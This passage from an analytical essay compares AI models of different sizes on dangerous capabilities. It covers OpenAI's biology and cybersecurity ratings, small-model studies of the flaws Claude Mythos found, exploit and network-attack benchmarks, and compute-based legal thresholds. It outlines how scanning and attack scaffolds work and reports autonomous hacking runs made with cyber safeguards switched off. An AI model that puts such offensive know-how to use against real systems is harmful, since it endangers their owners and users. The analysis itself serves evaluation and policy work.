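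However, the capture-the-flag set is weak evidence for such an argument. Sol had nearly reached the maximum score, and OpenAI retired the set in September because it was too easy for newer models. A test like this can rank models, but it cannot show how far apart they are on much harder work.

In biology, models can rank differently on the High tests than on the Critical tests. OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical biological capability because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. But OpenAI did run the Critical tests on GPT-6 Sol, which allows a check of this reasoning. The table gives the scores of GPT-6 Sol and two stronger models. Higher is better except in the last row.

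| Critical test in biology | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells will assemble around their DNA | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| How a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

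GPT-6 Sol had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on virology and on unpublished protocols, yet it scored slightly higher than both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on two of these four tests. The differences are tiny and may be chance, but they show that a lower score on laboratory troubleshooting does not guarantee a lower score on biological design. OpenAI's conclusion about Luna is still reasonable, mainly because the stronger models all missed the thresholds. The conclusion is strongest for the coronavirus test, where they missed by a wide margin, and weakest for the viral-shell test, where a gain of 0.07 would have been enough to reach the threshold.

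The finding for Sol is also uncertain, and any error in it carries over to the smaller models. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. Scores for the same model can also change between tests. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) set by the security company Irregular, which involved attacking real software and hardware. In September, Irregular reported 34 of 226 (15%) for the same model. The set of challenges had changed, so the model may not have improved, but a shift of that size might overturn a rule-out with a narrow margin.

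OpenAI extended the July finding a second time in August. It judged the updated Luna to be below Critical because its measured abilities were similar to those of the July Luna, which had never been given the Critical test. The cyber results came from a near-final version of the updated model, though OpenAI says it added no training meant to raise cyber ability between that version and release. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion is less certain than the original finding for Sol.

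The argument works best for models whose weights the developer keeps private. Specialised training can improve one ability without changing a model's size. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes one such model, which the company sells, as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. If Luna's weights were public, anyone could give it similar training, and its rank below an unmodified Sol would no longer settle the question. The developer would have to fine-tune Luna before comparing the two.

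### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

The top-tier model's result can rule out a dangerous capability in the lower tiers only if the top-tier model is below the threshold. This stopped being possible with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity when it released the model on 3 September.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

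Irregular's results were less decisive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. A developer relying only on Irregular's tests might have rated Astra below Critical.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September. OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in them by comparison with Astra, so it compared them with GPT-5.6 Sol instead. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as that model and Luna performed worse, and OpenAI rated both High but not Critical. It based this decision on automated tests, without a laboratory exercise like Astra's. On Sandbox Bench, the hardest of those tests, which consists almost entirely of previously unknown flaws, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and the two smaller models broke one each.

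GPT-6 is a good example of the separation claim holding in cybersecurity. The top model was above the Critical threshold and the next tier down was below it. Their scores were far enough apart that small changes in testing would probably not have altered the result.

### The next tier down reaches Critical

The separation lasted less than three months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released on 17 November are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra is rated High in self-improvement.

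| Release | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |

GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level 75 days after Astra. GPT-6 Sol was still below it on 22 September, so the lag between the two sizes was between 19 and 75 days, shorter than the upper limit of four months for Anthropic's Sonnet. A policy of withholding only Astra would have kept Critical cyber capability from the public in September but allowed its release in GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

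The newer Sol is also much cheaper to use than GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated Critical. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. Two models with the same overall score can differ in cybersecurity, but the shared Critical rating suggests that Sol's gains extend to cyberattacks.

Some of the saving comes from shorter answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and describes Sol as the efficient choice for everyday work. A lower cost per task therefore doesn't prove that a model has fewer parameters. OpenAI may also have changed the size of the model it calls Sol, which was the top tier in July and the second tier from September. The ratings show that the capability moved down a tier very quickly. This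 is consistent with the capability needing fewer parameters over time, but the ratings don't measure how many it needs.

A single rule about which model size to release cannot fit self-improvement, cybersecurity and biology. Withholding GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept back the only model rated High in self-improvement, but another model rated Critical in cybersecurity would still have been released. In biology, all tiers have shared the same rating since July.

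### An outside test of both Astra models

The UK AI Security Institute provides independent evidence on the gap between Astra and the earlier Sol. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. That network had weak defences. The institute then built networks that were harder to attack, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

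The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

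Real attacks would be harder than this test. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The error makes the result a less useful measure of the models' absolute ability, but it explains less of the difference between them if they all had the same head start.

The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It is weaker evidence about size, because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model and, by September, also a lower tier. GPT-6.2 Sol would be a better comparison because it is from the same generation as GPT-6.2 Astra and has the same cyber rating.

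## Small models and the software flaws found by Claude Mythos

In April 2026, the security company AISLE argued that small models with a good scaffold can do much of the work of a very strong model in finding software flaws, which is one part of a cyberattack. Anthropic had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. AISLE gave flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. If these models can do what Mythos did, withholding the largest model protects the public less than it seems to. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using widely available models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

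### Eight models and two showcased flaws

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE founder Stanislav Fort describes tests on flaws in two free operating systems. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw could give an attacker full control of a machine over the network, but it was a common type of programming mistake. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine and was much harder to spot because it depended on several conditions that normally cannot occur together.

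Fort cut out the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw and asked eight models to assess it. Each model could reply only once and had no tools. Fort graded the answers on the OpenBSD flaw from A to F.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 3.6B | found | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | found | B+ |
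| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 32B | found | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 5.1B | found | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 37B | found | B− |
| Kimi K2 | not given | not given | found | A− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | secret | secret | found | C+ |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | not given | found | D |

All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. DeepSeek R1, which has more than five times as many parameters, dismissed the crucial step, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

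Fort concludes that skill in cybersecurity is "jagged" and does not rise smoothly with size. This is true across developers, but their models differ in much besides size, and the ordering claim is about models within one family. The only family here with two sizes is gpt-oss, and its larger model did far better on the harder flaw. Each model gave only one reply, so some of the grades might change in a second run.

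### Recognising code that is safe

Fort also tested for false alarms by giving more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The smaller gpt-oss model judged it correctly, but the larger one did not, nor did Claude Sonnet 4.5 or any GPT-4.1 model. Fort describes the pattern as close to "inverse scaling", in which smaller models do better.

Within most families, however, the larger models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Of the 13 Claude models, only Opus 4.6 was clearly right, and every Haiku model was wrong. The gpt-oss pair is the only clear case of a smaller model beating a larger one from the same family, and it rests on a single question from a public set that many models had probably seen in training.

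A reader then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code. Fort responded by testing six models three times each on both versions of the code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Three of the models, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, reported a flaw every time on both versions. Their success in the original test is therefore weak evidence that they understood the code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six runs.

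### Searching without being shown where to look

The main objection to AISLE's test is that it gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find that code in a much larger program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester, adds that AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw hinted at what was wrong. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully independent search, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in a similar way.

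Mythos had a scaffold too, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies then each focused on one file, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a report. A final copy checked whether the reported flaw was real and important. On OpenBSD, about a thousand such runs cost under $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other problems. Nobody told the model which function to examine or what kind of mistake to expect.

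Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test closer to these conditions. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and, separately, only the relevant function. Each model had eight attempts at each version. The table shows how many attempts had the right flaw as the model's main finding, even if the explanation was incomplete.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
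|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

These four models succeeded in 3 of 64 attempts when given the whole file and in 55 of 64 when given only the function. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, never made either flaw its main finding when it had the whole file, and Semgrep's figures for its function-only attempts are inconsistent. Whether a model saw the whole file or just the function mattered far more than which model it was. The large American models did no better overall than Qwen when they had to search for the flaws.

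Semgrep did not test Mythos, however, and eight attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success. Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw only in the course of a thousand runs, although most of those runs focused on other files.

### A scanner built on small models

AISLE answered the objection by building a simple scanner, nano-analyzer, and running it on whole codebases. As Fort, in *System Over Model*, explains, the scanner sends every file through the same three stages:

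- A small model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it.
- The model looks for flaws, using the briefing and worked examples of common mistakes.
- The model reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and a final call decides whether to keep it.

The model never chooses where to look and cannot run the program. Fort mainly used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time.

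Fort first tested the scanner with six models on the 1,653-line file containing the known FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the corrected file. With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b was right about the corrected code in all three runs, but with a plain prompt and the same weights it had been wrong every time. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with the scanner, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. This comparison somewhat favors the scanner, because Semgrep counted only a model's main finding and AISLE had written its prompts for this general type of flaw.

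Size still made a difference on a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The full GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, while the mini and nano versions each found it in one. Fort also says the scanner would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system has found.

AISLE then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and the total cost, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the model comparisons, was less than $100. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's own checks, and AISLE used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years.

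These results answer part of the objection, since a small model found new flaws without anyone showing it the right code. But AISLE does not report how many of the 30 to 40 were false alarms, and it does not claim that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

An independent rerun gives a better idea of how often the scanner raises false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar describes running it with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings. After checking them all against the code, clearbluejar judged only one to be a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. The 21 findings from gpt-oss-20b were similarly poor and did not include the known flaw either.

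Both omissions were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the critical file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. The smaller gpt-oss model had found it the first time, but the scanner's review stage had dropped it. That stage kept it in 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

clearbluejar then reduced the false alarms by adding a stage that prompted the same model to judge whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to four. The new stage kept the known flaw in all five trials. A person would still have to check the remaining findings, and the stage may work less well on other code because clearbluejar designed it after seeing the false alarms.

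*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate scaffold. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro used it to find a flaw that Mythos had reported first. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39.

### Finding and confirming a flaw

An attacker has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, build a working exploit and often use it as part of a longer campaign. Model size matters more for some of these steps than for others.

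Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is than earlier models at finding software flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might also have found many of them with that budget. In curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI systems had already searched thoroughly, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

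AISLE makes a stronger claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where Fort says the company's full system matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at building exploits. Fort cites public records that credit AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD flaws each. Such counts depend on how hard each company looked and what it has disclosed. AISLE also does not say which models it used to find each flaw, so the record cannot show that small ones were enough.

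Model size seems to matter more when a flaw involves a longer path through the code. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models, all using the same scaffold, a program's complete code and a description of a flaw in it, and asked them to locate the flaw. The 4B model beat the 9B model on the easiest cases, but only the 27B model located any flaws in the hardest cases, and it found 4 of 31.

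In the GPT-5.6 family, smaller models found more instances of one common type of web flaw, which lets users reach data belonging to someone else. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measured how many of 144 known flaws each model found. Luna, the smallest of the family, found 34.5%, Terra 29.4%, and Sol, the largest, 24.7%. Mythos found 13.9%, but Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method. The comparison within GPT-5.6 is fairer and counts against the claim that larger models find more flaws of this type, though a gap of about ten points on 144 flaws could be due to chance.

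One way to confirm a flaw is to produce an input that makes the program crash. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen models of 4B to 35B parameters could do this in one scaffold. The models were given a description of the flaw, and in nearly every run the researchers examined, they identified the right function and explanation. The difficulty was turning the explanation into a working input. In one run, the model submitted 243 inputs, all with the same small formatting error.

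On the six easier tasks, the 4B model from the Qwen3.5 generation succeeded in 14 of 18 runs and the 27B model in 17. On the four harder tasks, the 4B and 9B models each failed in all 12 runs, and the 27B model succeeded in one. Moving to a later generation at the same size improved results much more than increasing the size had. The 27B model from Qwen3.6 succeeded in four of 12 runs, and the one from Qwen3.8 succeeded in eight when García-Carrasco and colleagues compressed its weights to make it run faster. Without compression, it succeeded in four, because seven of its runs reached the two-hour limit. These results are direct evidence against the stability claim in cybersecurity, though they come from only a few tasks.

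### Building an exploit and running a campaign

The gap between Mythos and smaller Claude models was much wider in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. It also gained full control of program execution on ten targets, while the other two models did not achieve this on any.

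Both results come from the company that sells Mythos, but ExploitBench, an outside benchmark, supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that every model could trigger the 41 known browser flaws in the test. In the standard scaffold, Mythos was the only model to achieve full code execution, which it did with 21 of the flaws. One other model did so with two flaws in a private scaffold. The GPT-6 tiers also had very different scores on this benchmark.

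Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It also found that building exploits helps confirm flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This is probably one reason Mythos raises fewer false alarms. AISLE's small models only described how an attack on the FreeBSD flaw might work. Some of the proposed attacks looked plausible, but AISLE did not build or test any of them.

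A campaign involves moving through a network from one machine to the next. In known, undefended settings, a scaffold can do much of this work. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold in which the model gives general orders, such as to scan a network or copy data, and ordinary programs carry them out. Small models with this scaffold succeeded in nine of ten simulated networks, while larger models with a plain command line succeeded in two. In a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, Claude Haiku 3.5 with the scaffold copied all 25 databases, but the larger Sonnet 4 without it obtained a single file.

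The scaffold supplied much of the hacking skill. When Singer and colleagues removed the general commands and left the models to choose among smaller steps, all ten models failed on all ten networks. The scaffold also relied on known flaws, the networks had no defenders, and only closed models gave meaningful results. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy suggests that a stronger model matters more when the scaffold does not already supply the means of attack.

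### A model or a model with its scaffold

A cyber test always measures a model together with its scaffold, the software and instructions around it. In Semgrep's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. This difference was larger than the one between the best and worst models tested without special scaffolds. The scaffold also affected exploit building in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which compared two scaffolds on 70 matched attempts, with the same model in each pair, and recorded 31 successes with one and 20 with the other.

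No single scaffold is best for every model. On VulnGym's hardest cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash located seven of 31 flaws with the OpenHands scaffold and three with Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 located two with OpenHands and four with Claude Code. Using the same scaffold for every model simplifies comparison but can favour one model over another. To judge what attackers could do, a developer needs to give each model size the scaffold that suits it best.

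Outsiders can also improve the scaffold long after a model's open release, as clearbluejar did with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published in 2025. A better scaffold might also help the larger model, so it does not necessarily change which size of model performs better.

Whether withholding Mythos kept a dangerous ability from the public therefore depends on the ability. Small public models could already find some serious flaws, so a threshold based on that skill alone would not have distinguished Mythos from them. In May 2026, Mythos was the only model on ExploitBench that reliably built browser exploits, so a threshold based on that skill would have set it apart from the others tested. A small model that could only find flaws would not meet OpenAI's first condition for Critical, which also requires working exploits.

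## Legal and proposed thresholds based on parameters, compute or prediction loss

Testing whether a model exceeds a hazard threshold is slow and never quite finished, because outsiders can keep improving the model's scaffold. Lawmakers have mostly preferred numbers that a developer knows before release, and have based rules on parameter count and training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a third measure, how well a model predicts text.

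### Parameter counts in American and European rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size. The model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A 7B model would therefore have fallen outside the definition however dangerous it was. The order did not specify whether to count total or active parameters, so it was unclear how it would apply to a model like gpt-oss-120b, which is well above the size threshold by total count but well below it by active count.

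The order's parameter count had little practical effect because, until the Commerce Department set other criteria, developers had to report only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a much lower parameter count to help identify general-purpose models rather than dangerous ones. Recital 98, which guides interpretation but is not binding, suggests treating models with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose if their developers trained them on a large amount of data. Annex XIII lists parameter count among seven criteria the European Commission weighs when deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk". The others include the training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. The annex gives no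 figure for parameters, so neither text sets a threshold between a family's largest model and the next size down.

### Compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve.

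In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission replaced the billion-parameter test of generality with a compute threshold. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if the model can generate text, speech, images or video from prompts and its training took more than 10²³ operations. A 1B model would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Dangerous modifications can use far less compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attempt to restore hazardous knowledge used 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion tokens, which is about 1/1,800 of the original compute.

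California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute figure.

### A small model measured against each line

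Suppose a developer trains an 8B model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reports for its Qwen3 family. By the usual estimate, the training compute is:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 4,500 tokens per parameter, over 200 times the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

| Rule | Line | The 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, definition (revoked) | Tens of billions of parameters | Below |
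| EU recital 98, general-purpose model | 1 billion parameters | Above |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations | Above, by a factor of 17 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Below, by a factor of 6 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Below, by a factor of 58 |

The developer would have to train the model on about 208 trillion tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 2,100 trillion to reach the American one. In practice, no model this small will cross either threshold through pre-training alone.

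The EU threshold of 10²⁵ training operations happens to fall between the 70B and 405B Llama 3 models, where the separation claim would put it. The April 2024 version of the 70B model took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the 405B model took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so only the larger is presumed to pose systemic risk. But the two sizes score only two to six points apart on hazardous knowledge, and Meta found no significant uplift from either.

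### Whether the rules cover distilled models

Distillation is the obvious way to put a large model's ability into a small one without much compute. The AI Act covers it in part. Recital 111 counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if a teacher with 400 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens for the 8B model, this would add:

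2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations

The total would be 2.5 × 10²⁴, still a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. If that counted too, any model distilled from a teacher above the threshold would also be above it.

California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it does not mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

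Even the original clause would probably not have covered the 8B model. A modern data-centre chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training the model would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million at $2 to $4 each.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to prepare safeguards. It is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it against chip purchases or cloud bills. Capability tests lack these practical advantages. They need a finished model, give only a lower bound on what the model can do, and produce results that are open to dispute.

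A high threshold also spares small developers. At the same chip speed and prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million to $280 million, which few companies can afford.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need. They do not claim that compute measures danger. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Their argument is therefore stronger against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models than against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones.

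In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Much of a model's usefulness also comes after training, from tools or more computation per answer. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds, so the two sides differ mainly on how much a compute filter misses between updates.

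The shift to reasoning models made that problem more pressing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that most frontier AI laws assumed capability comes from scaling up pre-training, at a time when companies were turning to reasoning during use. The EU and California count the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute it later uses to reason for users.

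### Dangerous models below the American line

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes training done after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic gave every Claude model it released between February and October 2026 its ASL-3 safeguards or the CB-1 safeguards that succeeded them. Several models that Anthropic treated as a biological hazard must therefore be below the compute thresholds in California and New York.

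Anthropic may still have to publish a safety framework, because California's law covers a large developer with even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure does not rule out that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a company that trained only a model like the smaller Claudes would not have to publish one.

The compute threshold may also become less effective over time, as a parameter limit does, though probably more slowly. Nesov guessed that training methods introduced in 2026 achieve the same results with about a third of the compute. If training Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer using those methods could match it with about 10²⁶. This is an outsider's guess, but it shows how a model could fall below a fixed threshold without being less capable.

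### Harmful campaigns that need little compute

Lowering the threshold seems the natural remedy, and Puri tested a version of this idea by simulating how much computing power an attacker would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Each simulation was based on a real case, such as an automated disinformation campaign from the Brexit referendum with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, audio and images, measured the computing power each piece required on an Nvidia V100 (an older data-centre chip), and varied assumptions such as model size and message length.

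Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri then ran the same measurements on five ordinary uses of AI:

- recognising objects for self-driving cars
- predicting protein structures
- transcribing calls
- detecting spam
- training a recommendation system

The research and business uses each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the compute used for one academic protein experiment. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the researchers and businesses.

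These simulations mostly measure the compute needed to *run* models, so they are most directly evidence against export controls and other limits on access to chips. The legal thresholds above apply to training, and they don't cover these campaigns because all the models Puri considered are below the EU's systemic-risk line.

The result also depends on the kind of harm. Puri accepts that limits on compute would still hinder harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. The cyberattacks that led to GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating involved up to 64 copies of a frontier model working for more than a day, and a compute threshold may still be a useful filter for that kind of danger.

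### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by a result of training, perplexity, instead of by the compute that goes into it. Perplexity is the measure of prediction that showed how weak Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

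Perplexity depends on the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pre-training loss. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

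overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's values. The last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
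| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

One advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that it still covers a model if a better method lets the developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute. Such improvements are now coming quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years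 at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR supports perplexity as a natural basis for limits, but that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code.

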